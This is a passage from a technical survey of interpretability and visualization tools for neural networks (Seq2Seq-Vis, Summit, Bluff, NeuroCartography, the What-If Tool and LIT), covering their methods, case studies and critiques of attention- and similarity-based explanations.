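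Seq2Seq-Vis draws the source words in blue and the translated words in yellow, and connects them with lines whose width shows the attention weight. It lists the most likely alternatives and their probabilities below each translated word, and shows the tree of partial translations from the beam search below those.

Encoder and decoder vectors have no such natural visual form, so the system searches the training data for similar vectors. It stores the vectors for 50,000 training sentences in advance. For any vector in the current translation, it finds the twenty closest and lists the sentences they come from, with the matching word highlighted. A projection shows each sentence as a path through its successive vectors, with the neighbours as dots nearby. The team tried adding line charts like those in LSTMVis, but the experts they worked with rejected them as too noisy for this purpose.

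### One missing word

The main example is the German sentence "Die längsten Reisen fangen an, wenn es auf den Straßen dunkel wird", which means that the longest journeys begin when it gets dark in the streets. A model trained on a small collection of translated talks produced "The longest journey begins, when it gets to the streets". The translation omits *dunkel* (dark), and the error could come from any of the five stages. Strobelt and colleagues call the example a case study, but it is a usage scenario about a real model, because the analyst is unnamed and they describe no session with a real person.

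The analyst starts with the encoder. Most of the twenty nearest neighbours of *dunkel* are similar uses of the word, with a few oddities such as "db", so the encoder seems to have represented it well.

She then looks at the decoder. The vectors for "gets" and "streets" lie close together and share neighbours. A decoder vector is useful for predicting the next word, so she shifts the highlighting in the neighbour list one word to the right. The highlighted words now include "dark", "darker" and "darkness", so the decoder was in a suitable position to produce the missing word.

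The attention line for the step after "gets" connects strongly to *dunkel*, so she rules out a fault in the attention too. In the list of predictions, "to" is only slightly ahead of "dark". Beam search should correct a mistake this small, but "dark" doesn't appear in the search tree. She concludes that the search was too narrow and dropped the better word too early.

Finally, she clicks on "dark" in the list of predictions. Seq2Seq-Vis holds the translation fixed up to that word and continues the search from there, and the model completes the sentence correctly. She can record the case as a search error that selecting "dark" corrects.

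The forced word is the strongest evidence in the example. It shows that the model could produce the right sentence and that a single choice prevented it. It doesn't explain why the trained model ranked "to" above "dark". It also isn't quite enough to show that the search was at fault, because the correct sentence must also have a higher total probability than the wrong one. Strobelt and colleagues say it does but give no totals, and add only that a larger K would probably have helped.

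Increasing K for every sentence is also risky. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, developed a slow search that is guaranteed to find the translation with the highest probability, and ran it on 2,169 English sentences. For 51.8% of them, the most probable translation was empty. The average score on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, fell from 30.3 with a beam of ten to 2.1 with the exact search. An LSTM model had nearly the same problem, with 47.7% empty translations. Each additional word lowers the total probability, and these models favoured short outputs so heavily that an imperfect search produced better translations than an exact one. An engineer who responded to the *dunkel* error by widening the beam everywhere could fix that sentence and make many others worse.

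### What users could change

Forcing a word is an intervention because the user changes part of the calculation and sees how the output changes. With ActiVis and LSTMVis, users could inspect a model's activations but not alter them. Seq2Seq-Vis runs a live model, built on the open-source translation library OpenNMT, and lets users replace a source word with one that has a similar vector, type in a new source sentence or the beginning of a translation, choose a different next word, or redirect the attention for one word. The system then shows the old and new results together.

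Some of these features already existed in a tool that Lee, Shin and Kim built at the Korean company Naver and described in *Interactive Visualization and Manipulation of Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2017). Users could extend branches that the beam search had discarded and adjust attention weights with a slider. Strobelt and colleagues say they followed this prototype. Their contribution was to combine such changes with a view of every stage and the lookup of training examples. In a short companion paper, *Debugging Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Seq2Seq-Vis* (2018), they describe the purpose as "causal relationship testing".

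The first of three further use cases for these functions examines a model that converts dates to a standard format, a toy problem with a known solution. When the user compares "March 21, 2000" with "May 21, 2000", attention for the month falls on "r" and "c" in March and on "y" in May. This is as it should be, since both months begin with "Ma" and only the later letters distinguish them. The encoder paths also separate at these letters. After "Ma", the nearest neighbours are split almost equally between March and May.

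The second model writes short summaries of news sentences. The user takes a sentence about a Russian defence minister's call for a joint front against terrorism and forces different words into the summary. Replacing "for" with "on" leads the model to add "on world leaders", which keeps the summary grammatical, and the alternative summaries range from five to thirteen words. One early word can determine much of the summary, so the team added controls for length and word choice to the underlying software.

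The last case uses a German-to-English model trained on 3.96 million examples. When it produces "he", some attention already goes to the distant verb *gesprochen* (spoken), and the neighbours' next words are forms of the same verb. The model seems to be preparing for the verb one word early. A different, under-trained model repeats itself with "in Stuttgart in Stuttgart", and its path in the projection forms a loop. Forcing another word breaks the repetition but, as with the missing *dunkel*, this fixes only the one sentence and doesn't change the model.

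Strobelt and colleagues acknowledge that the projections don't reflect word order well and that the tool handles only text. Support for other models depends on developers letting the tool both read and change the models' internals. They had not yet studied long-term use and had only early feedback from the first two months after release.

### Whether attention and neighbours explain an output

The analyst in the *dunkel* example ruled out three of the five stages by looking at attention lines and neighbours. Critics doubt that either shows what caused an output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that very different attention weights could produce equivalent predictions across a range of language tasks. If so, a thick line to a word doesn't prove that the model needed that word. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that whether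 attention explains an output depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model. The alternative weights they constructed did poorly on a simple diagnostic test, so they concluded that attention might still be useful.

The evidence closest to the *dunkel* example comes from Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*. They used an LSTM model from OpenNMT and the same 2014 collection of German and English talks. For each word of the translation, they shuffled the attention weights, made them all equal, or removed the largest, and then checked whether the model still produced the same word. In one sentence, it translated *verfügbar* as "accessible" even when most of the attention went to *alle* (everyone) and none to *verfügbar*.

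At least one of the three changes left the word intact for 68% of function words, such as "the" and "of", but for only 21% of content words. "Dark" is a content word, so the analyst's reading of the thick line is more plausible than the title of Jain and Wallace's paper suggests. The 21% is a minimum, though, since other weights might have preserved more words. Attention reveals much less about why a translation stops too soon. Moradi and colleagues could change the weights and still get the same end-of-sentence marker in 94% of cases, and they advise against using attention to debug early endings.

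In an example from Lee and colleagues, attention clearly did matter. Their model was translating the English word "tone" in a sentence about a bass player. With high weights on "highly" and "tone", it favoured the Korean word for a tone of voice. When a user moved the weight to "distinctive", it favoured the word for timbre, which was correct. Whether attention matters therefore varies from word to word, and users have to change the weights to find out. Users of Seq2Seq-Vis could do this, but the analyst in the *dunkel* example relied on the width of the line.

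The question is still open for transformers. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, call it contested. They raised the attention that small language models paid to function words and punctuation by 16–24% and found little or no benefit. However, they confirmed the increase only for words five positions away, and the cases where they report no effect are at longer distances.

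Nearest neighbours have a similar weakness. Strobelt and colleagues describe them in one place as a proxy for understanding a decision, but elsewhere say the system shows the "origin" of decisions by relating them to training examples. A training example is part of a prediction's origin if the prediction would have been different without it. Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, warn that there is "no guarantee that similarity reflects 'influence' at all". They found only modest agreement between rankings based on similarity and rankings from more computationally demanding methods that estimate influence from the mathematics of training.

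They also tested influence directly by deleting training examples and retraining the model. In a task that sorted film reviews by sentiment, deleting the 500 most similar examples lowered the probability of the original prediction by 0.43 to 0.54 on average, about as much as the more computationally intensive methods did. Deleting 500 random examples lowered it by only 0.02. The effect was much smaller with 50 deletions, where removing similar examples lowered the probability by 0.03 to 0.07, compared with 0.03 for random ones. Seq2Seq-Vis shows twenty neighbours, and for the large translation model it searches only about one in eighty of the training sentences. These neighbours are good evidence of what a vector represents, which is how the analyst used them for *dunkel*, but poor evidence of which training sentences caused the model's behaviour.

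The group then moved further towards letting users intervene in a model's decisions. In *Visual Interaction with Deep Learning Models through Collaborative Semantic Inference*, Gehrmann, Strobelt and colleagues (2019) classify ActiVis, LSTMVis and Seq2Seq-Vis as tools for "interactive observation", in which users can change inputs or follow a calculation forwards but can't start from a desired output and work back. They argue that developers should build models with "hooks", intermediate choices that people can understand and control. For example, their summarization model first marks which words of a document are important enough to include in the summary, and the user can change the marks.

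Other researchers built on the beam-search tree. *Revealing the Unwritten* (2023) traces a line of such tools from Lee and colleagues through Seq2Seq-Vis, and *generAItor* (2024) makes the tree the main view and automatically marks loops like the one in the Stuttgart example. With *ConceptViz* (2025), a user names a concept in ordinary language, finds internal features of a language model that seem to match it, and strengthens or weakens them to see whether the output changes accordingly. *TokenScope* (Esmaeili and Fard, 2026), a tool for language models that write computer code, keeps the forced-word feature almost unchanged. The user replaces any word or symbol, and the model continues from there on a new branch. The tool also displays attention, but Esmaeili and Fard consider attention alone an incomplete guide to a model's decisions, so they show it with several measures of the model's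 uncertainty at each step.

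## The case for summarising a network before drawing it: Summit

LSTMVis starts from a phrase that the user picks, because its designers had learned little from overviews of all the hidden states. *Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) defends the opposite order for image classifiers. A program first condenses what a network does with a whole class of images into a small graph, which people then explore. The team worked at Georgia Tech, and one member, Duen Horng Chau, had also helped design ActiVis.

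### Why a whole class

Most methods for explaining image classifiers dealt with one image or one neuron at a time. An explanation of a single photograph might highlight a fish, the water or the angler. To find out which matters for the class, the user has to compare explanations of many photographs, which Hohman and colleagues say quickly becomes tiresome. The designers of CNNVis had already objected that pictures of single neurons don't show how neurons work together. A developer deciding whether to trust a model's labels for a class needs to know which features the model generally uses to recognise that class.

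Among earlier systems, ActiVis averages activations over a class but doesn't show the connections between neurons, while CNNVis shows connections but suits only a small number of classes. Summit was meant to handle all 1,000 classes and 1.2 million training images of ImageNet. The team demonstrated it on InceptionV1, a widely used convolutional network whose top five predictions include the right class 89.5% of the time.

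The drawback of summarising first is that users see only what the program selects as important, so the selection rules matter a lot.

### Counting the strongest channels

InceptionV1 has nine main layers, from mixed3a near the input to mixed5b near the output. For each image, Summit takes the largest value in each channel's map. A channel that responds to dog ears therefore gets a high value if a clear ear appears anywhere in the image. An average over the map would dilute the signal from a small ear.

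The program then decides which channels to record for that image. One possible rule is to take a fixed number, such as the top three. The other divides each maximum by the total for that image and layer, so that the shares add up to 1, and takes channels from the largest down while their combined share stays within a limit. (The printed formula sums over images, but the text says that each image's shares add up to 1.) An invented layer with five channels shows the difference:

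| Channel maxima | Shares of the total | "Top 3" keeps | A 70% limit keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 6, 3, 2, 1 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 3 channels | 2 channels |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0.20 each | 3 channels | 3 channels |

In the first image, two channels total exactly 0.70, and a third would raise the total to 0.85. In the second, three channels total 0.60, and a fourth would raise the total to 0.80. The limit keeps fewer channels when a few dominate, but in the second image it drops two channels as strong as the three it keeps.

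Hohman and colleagues chose the second rule because a few channels usually had much higher maxima than the rest, and they set the limit at 3%. Their formula leaves out the channel that crosses this limit, while their description in words seems to include it. The difference matters because the limit is so low. If the strongest channel had 5% of the total, the formula would record nothing for that image.

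For each class, Summit then counts the images in which it recorded each channel. If the two invented images were a whole class and ties went to the lower-numbered channel, the 70% limit would give counts of 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0. CNNVis instead stored the average activation for each class. A few extreme images can distort an average but hardly affect a count. But a count doesn't show how strong the activations were.

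### Tracing and ranking the connections

The next step is to find out which earlier channels feed a later one. In a convolutional layer, the map of channel j is, before the activation function, a sum with one term for each channel in the layer below:

Yⱼ = X₁ ∗ K₁ⱼ + X₂ ∗ K₂ⱼ + … + Xₙ ∗ Kₙⱼ

Here Xᵢ is the map of earlier channel i, Kᵢⱼ is the small window of weights that connects it to channel j, and ∗ means sliding the window across the map. Each term is a map of what one earlier channel contributes to channel j at each position. Summit takes the largest value in this map as the influence of channel i on channel j.

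For each image and each later channel, Summit records the five earlier channels with the most influence. The team used a fixed number here because a few channels dominated the influence values less often. Summit then weights the edge between two channels by the number of images in the class for which the earlier channel is in the later one's top five. If a "finger" channel is among the top five influences on a "hand" channel in 900 images, their edge has a weight of 900. Some connections in InceptionV1 pass through an inner layer between two main layers. For these, Summit uses the smaller of the two weights along the path.

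The resulting graph has a few thousand channels and a few hundred thousand edges, far too many to draw. Summit selects the important channels with Personalized PageRank, a variant of the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages. It scores each channel by how much time a random walker would spend there while moving between channels, favouring heavy edges, and occasionally jumping to a channel that the class often activates. A channel scores well if many images of the class activate it and it has strong connections to other high-scoring channels.

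Before ranking the channels, Summit scales the activation counts in each layer to between 0 and 1 by dividing them by the layer's largest count. It then runs the ranking algorithm for 100 iterations, which takes about 30 seconds per class. In each layer, it keeps the highest-scoring channels until their scores add up to 7.5% of the layer's total. Hohman and colleagues call these channels and the edges between them an attribution graph. Interpretability researchers later gave the same name to a differently computed graph for language models.

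A workstation with eight graphics processors took less than 24 hours to process all 1,000 classes. Users need only a web browser, because the program has done the heavy computation in advance. One of the team's stated goals was to let people without expensive hardware study a large network.

### The three views

Summit's interface has three coordinated views. The Embedding View is a UMAP projection that shows each class as a dot and places classes that activate the same channels close together. Users can switch between layers and watch the dots move. The Class Sidebar lists the classes by their similarity to the selected one. For each class, it also shows the network's accuracy and a small histogram of the network's predicted probabilities. Users can sort the list by accuracy to find the classes that the network handles worst.

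The Attribution Graph View fills most of the screen. Each layer is a row, with the last layer at the top, and each channel appears as a synthetic image optimised to excite it. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) warn in *Don't trust your eyes* that such images can mislead, because networks process them along largely different paths from natural images. When the user points at a channel, Summit also shows the ten patches from real photographs that excite it most and highlights its connections.

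A larger picture means that more images of the class activate the channel, and a thicker edge means more influence. In layer mixed5a, the strawberry class has a few large channels, while the drum class has many small ones. The team interprets this to mean that the network already has specific detectors for strawberries by this layer but has to combine several detectors to recognise a drum. If a graph is too crowded, the user can hide the less important channels with a slider.

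### People holding fish

The main example is the tench, a yellow-brown fish that InceptionV1 recognises accurately. Near the input, its graph contains many channels for fingers, hands and people but none for fish or water. Channels for fish and scales first appear in a middle layer, mixed4d, and they respond to the fish's body, not its eyes, face or fins. One channel, which the team labelled "hands holding fish", draws on earlier channels for scales, people and fish. The researchers checked the training photographs and found that most show a person holding the fish.

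They then looked at the lionfish, which people don't normally hold because its spines are venomous. As they expected, its graph has no channels for people. It also has few for parts of a fish. Most of its channels respond to textures such as stripes and quills, and these feed a late channel for orange fish in water. The comparison is a useful check on the method because it gave a different result for a class with different photographs.

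Hohman and colleagues call the tench prediction "dependent" on the hands-holding-fish feature. Later work on other classifiers supports only part of this claim. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) describes a method that alters an image so that a classifier predicts a chosen class. When the chosen class was "tench", some images gained human fingers or even faces, so signs of people counted as evidence for a tench in that classifier.

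Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, took the Summit result to imply that a classifier would be weak at recognising tench without people, and tested this on photographs from Google Images. Their classifier recognised all 40 tench held by people, 39 of 40 in a net and 35 of 40 underwater. "Tench without people" is therefore too broad a description of the weakness, since the classifier recognised almost every fish in a net. Forty photographs of each kind is a small sample, and even the underwater result is only a modest drop. If InceptionV1 behaves in the same way, people in the photograph help it to recognise a tench but are rarely essential.

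### Four other explorations

The team also noticed that some classes moved a long way in the Embedding View from one layer to the next. The horse cart starts close to machines such as the harvester and snowplough, moves close to animals such as the bison and ox in the middle layers, and returns to the machines at the end. Its graph contains wheels, people and parts of horses, which fits a class that is partly machine and partly animal.

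The researchers also looked at which channels the graphs for black bears and brown bears share. The two classes have many features in common in the middle layers and later separate into channels for black or brown fur and faces. Hohman and colleagues infer that InceptionV1 probably tells the two apart by colour, as a person might. They could have tested this by recolouring photographs of bears, but they don't report doing so.

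The Summit team also found five channels that were strongly active whatever the image showed, including one that responds to the picture's frame. These channels had seemed important for many classes. The team excluded them from the calculation and regenerated all the graphs.

The last exploration led to the idea that a network might be able to classify some images without using its later layers, because classes such as zebra have only a few important channels in the middle layers. Hohman and colleagues outline such a classifier but don't build it. They also note that InceptionV1 may be a special case, because its training includes extra outputs partway through the network.

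Summit's developers made all of these discoveries themselves. They presented the tool to machine-learning researchers at company and government laboratories and discussed long-term studies there, but they report no session in which an outside user worked with it. The discoveries concern a real network, and the one about the tench was traced to a real peculiarity of the data. These results show what people who know the tool thoroughly can find with it, which is weaker evidence of usefulness than the three short ActiVis sessions, where employees examined their own models.

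### Contribution and necessity

The channel counts measure how often a channel is strongly active on images of a class, but they don't compare that class with others. This is why the five channels that were always active looked important. The team caught them because they were extreme, but a channel that responds to any sharp edge, for example, could still rank high for a class without helping the network identify that class.

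The edges are better founded, because a large influence value is part of the sum that produces the later channel, not just a sign that two channels are active on the same images. But the largest value comes from a single position in the image, which may not be where the later channel is active, and contributions from other channels can cancel it there. The top-five rule also ignores almost every channel that suppresses a later one, because negative contributions don't produce large maxima. CNNVis, by contrast, kept separate averages for positive and negative weights.

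Even a large contribution may be unnecessary if another channel provides the same information. Lakretz and colleagues settled this question for an LSTM by switching off units, but Hohman and colleagues removed nothing from their network. They acknowledge there is no consensus on how to compute attribution, and say their choice of thresholds made little difference when there were many images, but they give no figures.

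Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, test the connections in vision transformers by removing them one at a time. They begin with a photograph of, for example, a zebra and a copy in which software has painted the animal out. They replace the signal along one connection with the signal from the copy. If the network's score for "zebra" hardly changes, they discard the connection, and repeat this until only the important ones are left. Finally, they check whether the network still classifies images correctly when only those connections carry the original signals.

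Their graphs were up to ten times sparser than those from earlier methods. They also used the method on CLIP, a model that matches images with text and can mislabel an object if someone adds a misleading word to the picture. They found the connections that carry this effect and could then correct the model's behaviour by weakening the signals involved.

Testing connections by removing them takes much more computation than counting, and Żukowska and colleagues had to simplify the network's graph to make the search practical. Summit is quicker because it doesn't test connections. One compromise would be to run the removal test only on the few connections that Summit draws.

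### Bluff and NeuroCartography

The Georgia Tech group built two successors to Summit, both demonstrated on InceptionV1. The first, *Bluff* (Das, Park and colleagues, 2020), examines adversarial attacks, which add carefully chosen noise to an image, often too faint for a person to notice, to make a network mislabel it. Bluff compares ordinary images of the original class, ordinary images of the attacker's target class, and successfully attacked images. It uses medians instead of counts because the three sets differ in size. It can also highlight the channels whose median activation the attack raises or lowers most. This gives Bluff the baseline that Summit lacks, since a channel that is equally active with and without the attack doesn't stand out.

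In one example, an attack makes the network label diamondback snakes as vine snakes. It activates several channels that respond to blue objects, such as blue birds, although vine snakes are green. Das and colleagues also compared a weak attack with a strong one. The weak attack activated 28 channels that were important to neither snake, while the strong attack activated 9. Two other pairs of classes showed the same pattern, with 42 channels against 16 and 29 against 8. They conclude that weak attacks work by combining many unrelated features. That is plausible, but some of those channels may have no effect on the label. The team planned to let users delete channels and watch the prediction, which would show whether those channels affect it. They also left user studies for later.

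*NeuroCartography* (Park, Das and colleagues, 2021) addresses another weakness of Summit, which draws each channel separately even when several respond to the same thing, as several in InceptionV1 do to dog faces. NeuroCartography groups channels within a layer, as CNNVis did, but by a stricter test. It first looks for channels that share many of the 200 images that activate each most strongly, then checks whether they respond to the same parts of those images. Channels for cars and roads may pass the first check, because the two often appear together, but they fail the second. Hashing sorts similar channels into the same bucket, so the program doesn't have to compare every pair.

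Users can also activate a group artificially. NeuroCartography sets every value in the maps of the group's channels to 1 and passes the result forward through the network without an input image. Activating a group for dog faces, for example, activates later groups for furry dog faces. This intervention shows what the connections can transmit, but no photograph would produce such uniform maps, so real images may give different results.

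Of the three systems, only NeuroCartography has designers who report a study with outside participants. Park and colleagues recruited 244 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed them image patches for six channels at a time. Usually five channels came from one group and the sixth was an intruder. The workers chose the channels they thought belonged together. They wrongly included the intruder 11.8% of the time with NeuroCartography's groups and 6.1% of the time with hand-picked groups. The error rate for random sets was 30.6%. The groups therefore make sense to people who didn't build the system. The study didn't test whether the graph is accurate or whether it helps anyone improve a model.

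Grouping doesn't help with a channel that has several meanings. InceptionV1 has one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and NeuroCartography can't split it. In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) avoid the problem by not using the channel as the basic unit. They cut images into regions and cluster the regions by their activations across all the channels of a layer, so a concept can involve many channels, each of which can contribute to many other concepts. Their graph for the tow truck class shows a concept for a wheel on a road that combines earlier concepts for wheels and asphalt. They also tested their concepts by suppressing randomly chosen ones while the network classified images from 50 classes.

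## The case for one tool for many models: Google's Language Interpretability Tool

Summit suits image classifiers and LSTMVis suits recurrent networks, so someone who switches to another kind of model has to learn a new tool, if one exists. They may also have several questions about one model in one sitting, such as where it fails, why it failed on a particular sentence, and whether a small change to the sentence would have helped. Researchers at Google concluded that model builders needed one tool that accepts almost any model and combines many methods. Their fullest attempt is the Language Interpretability Tool (LIT) of 2020, which followed three earlier Google tools that worked with many models but helped answer fewer questions.

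### The Graph Visualizer and the Embedding Projector

The TensorFlow Graph Visualizer shows how the parts of a model connect. Like ActiVis, it draws the computation graph, in which each node is an operation (a step of the calculation). Google's researchers were already sketching their networks by hand to explain them to each other, but standard graph-drawing software produced a tangled diagram even for a beginner's example. The Visualizer therefore simplifies the graph before drawing it, as *Visualizing Dataflow Graphs of Deep Learning Models in TensorFlow* (Wongsuphasawat, Smilkov and colleagues, 2017) describes.

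The program first takes constants and logging operations out of the main diagram, which doesn't break any path because each connects to only one other operation. It then groups the remaining operations by the names developers gave them in the code, and merges all the edges between two groups into one. A whole layer appears as a box that the user can open. The program moves operations that connect to nearly everything, such as those that save the model, to the side of the screen and leaves small icons in their place.

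Wongsuphasawat and colleagues collected feedback from a questionnaire at Google, mailing lists and public articles. Some users checked that their code had produced the network they intended. Many kept renaming operations until the diagram matched their idea of the model, especially before showing it to others. The diagram works for any TensorFlow model, but it doesn't show what the model does with an input.

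The Embedding Projector visualises embeddings, which represent inputs such as words or songs as vectors. Smilkov, Reif and colleagues (2016), in *Embedding Projector*, interviewed engineers and researchers at Google and found that they commonly wanted to inspect a point's nearest neighbours, see the overall shape of the data, and find meaningful directions, such as the one from "man" to "woman". The tool offers PCA and t-SNE maps for the first two tasks. For the third, the user types two searches, and the program averages the points that match each one and uses the difference between the averages as an axis. If one group averages (1, 2) and the other (3, 2), the difference is (2, 0), and the axis separates points by their first coordinate only. In a collection of short email replies, such an axis revealed a surprisingly regular relationship between phrases ending in full stops and those ending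 in exclamation marks.

The Projector can display vectors from any model that produces them, and users can save a view for colleagues to open. But it shows one embedding at a time, and Smilkov and colleagues left comparing two embeddings to future work.

### The What-If Tool

Users of the What-If Tool change a model's inputs and watch its outputs, without seeing inside the model. This works for a neural network, a linear model or a model on somebody else's server. Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues developed the tool over 15 months of user studies (*The What-If Tool*, 2019). Four teams and eight individuals at their company used an early version on their own models in their daily work for two to three weeks. Wexler and colleagues thought a view of the model's internals would be useful, but it would have required code for each model, which the participants generally disliked writing.

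A user can edit an example and run the model again, or ask for the most similar example that received a different prediction. The tool calls this example a counterfactual. To find it, the program adds up the differences between two examples x and y:

d(x, y) = Σ |xₖ − yₖ| / σₖ + Σ pₘ

The first sum covers numeric features, and σₖ is the standard deviation of feature k. The second covers the categories in which x and y differ, and pₘ is the probability that two examples from the data share a value of category m. Suppose two people are 5 years apart in age and have different occupations. If the standard deviation of age is 10 years and two people in the data have the same occupation 10% of the time, their distance is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6.

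Wexler and colleagues demonstrate this on a network that predicts from census data whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. The network put one person with capital gains of $3,411 in the low-income class. Raising the gains to $20,000 lifted the score for high income from 0.336 to 0.991. Yet the nearest counterfactual, a similar person in the high-income class, had no capital gains at all. A partial dependence plot, which recalculates the prediction for a range of values of one feature, showed that small gains pushed the prediction toward low income, but zero gains, which 90% of the people in the data had, did not.

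In two case studies from a large technology company, users found real faults. A researcher noticed that the plot for one feature was flat for every example, although the feature should have mattered. A bug had kept the feature from reaching the model in production for some time. A software engineer compared two versions of a model that predicted a patient's health measurement and found that one almost always gave higher values. The code that prepared its training data had swapped the first and last measurements. The usual error figures looked reasonable because the test data contained the same mistake.

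This is better evidence of usefulness than the ActiVis sessions, which ended with observations and plans. Both users found the cause of an unsuspected fault in their own models without needing to see an activation. However, both faults were in the code that supplied the data, and a tool limited to inputs and outputs should be best at finding faults of that kind.

A third group, students at MIT, trained a linear classifier to imitate the Boston police's decisions to search or frisk people. For many encounters, the nearest counterfactual was nearly identical except for the officer's ID. The students had not expected the officer to matter more to the prediction than age, gender or race. Their result applies to the police only as far as the classifier imitates them accurately.

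The studies also led Wexler and colleagues to remove an interaction that visualization researchers would normally recommend. When a user moved the threshold for a positive prediction, all the data points immediately rearranged. Users found the constant movement confusing, so the team replaced the points with summary tables and curves.

### The argument for combining methods

*The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) starts from the premise that there is no "silver bullet" for analysing a model. Overall scores show that a model fails but not why, an explanation of one sentence may not hold for the next, and editing a sentence tests an explanation only for that sentence. People therefore have to move between methods. Existing tools made this hard because some gave only overall scores, others explained only single examples, and the more complete ones, including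 Seq2Seq-Vis and the What-If Tool, often worked with a narrow range of models. Tenney and colleagues say that switching tools or adapting research code could take days, but they give no measurements.

The team included Sebastian Gehrmann, who had helped build LSTMVis and Seq2Seq-Vis. Tenney and colleagues presented LIT in the system demonstrations track of EMNLP, a language processing conference, rather than at a visualization venue. The people they wanted to reach were more likely to be at EMNLP.

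### Matching the display to the model

LIT runs as a web page connected to a Python program. To add a model, its developer writes a short wrapper with a prediction function and two "specs" that list the types of the model's inputs and outputs. Each dataset also has a spec. The types describe what the data mean, so LIT can distinguish a vector that represents a sentence from a list of class probabilities, although both are lists of numbers.

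One of the examples in the paper is a model for textual entailment, which decides whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). Its specs could produce the following display:

| Declared type | What it contains | What LIT can show |
|---|---|---|
| Text segment | The premise or the hypothesis | Text that the user can edit |
| Class predictions, linked to the field "label" | A probability for each possible answer | Accuracy and a table of errors |
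| Embeddings | A vector for each example | A projection |
| Token gradients | The output's sensitivity to each token | A salience map |
| Attention heads | Attention weights | Lines between tokens |

A token is a word or part of a word. If a model declares no embeddings, the projection doesn't appear, but everything else still works. The component that calculates accuracy uses the link to "label" to find the correct answers.

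Shared types also reduce the amount of code. If every combination of ten models and eight methods needed its own code, developers would have to write 80 connections. With shared types they write ten wrappers and eight components, 18 pieces in all, and a new method immediately works with every model that declares the right fields. This reduction depends on developers accepting the same set of types, so LIT lets them define new ones.

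### From a group of examples to a changed sentence

LIT shows these components on one screen as coordinated views. When a user selects a clump of sentences in the projection, for example, the metrics table recalculates accuracy for that selection. The user can save the selection as a "slice" to return to later, or have LIT divide the data into slices automatically, for example by class.

For a single sentence from the slice, a salience map colours each token by its estimated importance. LIT offers several ways to estimate importance. One uses gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a token's vector changed slightly. Another, LIME, removes words at random and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs. The user can compare the maps, which may disagree.

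A map only suggests which words matter, so the next step is to change them. The user can edit the sentence by hand or have a generator produce new versions by replacing words from a list ("great" with "terrible"), translating the sentence into another language and back, or searching for a small change that makes the model fail. LIT records which original each new sentence came from. Side-by-side mode duplicates the displays so the user can compare the original with the new version, or two models on the same sentence.

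### Three case studies and their findings

The first case study tests whether BERT, trained to sort film reviews into positive and negative, can handle negation. A search for "not" found 56 reviews, all of which the model had classified correctly. Tenney and colleagues then examined "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie", where the salience map highlighted "not" and "ultimate". Removing "not" made the prediction strongly positive, and replacing "ultimate" with "worst" made it mildly positive. These edits support the map, at least for this sentence. The perfect score on the 56 reviews is not conclusive, because it would be compatible with an error rate of about 5% even if the reviews were a random sample of sentences with "not", and the search missed other negations, such as "never".

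The second case study is about coreference, the task of deciding whom a pronoun refers to. Winogender, a public test set, contains sentences with an occupation, another person and a pronoun, such as a technician, a customer and "she". The researchers selected occupations in which fewer than 25% of workers are women, then split the results by pronoun and correct answer. When the pronoun referred to the worker, the model was right 83% of the time for male pronouns and 37.5% for female ones.

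This is the most important of the three findings. Winogender's sentences come in versions that differ only in the pronoun, so the gap is hard to explain by anything else. Winogender was designed to expose this bias, and a short script could have calculated the same percentages. LIT's contribution was convenience, since it let the user go straight from a percentage to the sentences behind it.

The third case loosely follows the steps of Seq2Seq-Vis. T5, a transformer trained to summarise news articles, incorrectly generated that the cricketer Alastair Cook "was replaces as captain by former captain". The researchers found the example by plotting a quality score for each summary. Another module showed that the model had given "by" a probability of 28.7%. They then retrieved the 25 training examples with the most similar decoder vectors, which contained "captain" 34 times, "former" 16 times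 and "replaced by" three times. Tenney and colleagues take these counts as a sign that the training data had made the model more likely to produce the phrase.

The evidence for this is weak. Articles about cricket captains naturally contain the word "captain", and there are no counts from other articles for comparison. As Pezeshkpour and colleagues later warned, similar training examples aren't necessarily influential ones. The case study also lacks a test like the forced word in Seq2Seq-Vis, which at least showed that the model could have produced a better sentence. The developers carried out all three studies themselves, so the studies show what LIT can do but not whether other people could use it as successfully.

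### From single sentences to prompts

In 2022 the team renamed LIT the Learning Interpretability Tool because it now also accepted images and tables. PAIR's *Releases*, the release notes of Google's People + AI Research group, show that LIT had by then taken over several functions of the What-If Tool, including partial dependence plots and separate thresholds for different groups of people. The number of examples it could handle rose from about 10,000 to 100,000.

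Prompts to large language models can contain thousands of tokens, and a map that colours each one is almost unreadable. In *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, Tenney, Mullins and colleagues (2024) added a module to LIT that works with words, sentences or paragraphs. The user selects part of the model's answer, and the program calculates the gradient gᵢ of that part's score with respect to the vector xᵢ of each earlier token. It measures the token's importance by either the length of gᵢ or the dot product gᵢ · xᵢ. The choice matters, because for gᵢ = (3, 4) and xᵢ = (1, −1) the length is 5 and the dot product is −1. A sentence's score is the sum of its tokens' scores, which may make long sentences look too important. The team says this caused no major trouble in its examples.

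In one of these examples, an imaginary developer's model recommends dishes from a menu and suggests quiche to a customer who can't eat eggs. The salience map highlights a sample answer in the prompt. That answer correctly says that a soup contains onions, which the customer dislikes, but then adds "You have to try it". The developer recognises this as a copying mistake, corrects it and runs the prompt again.

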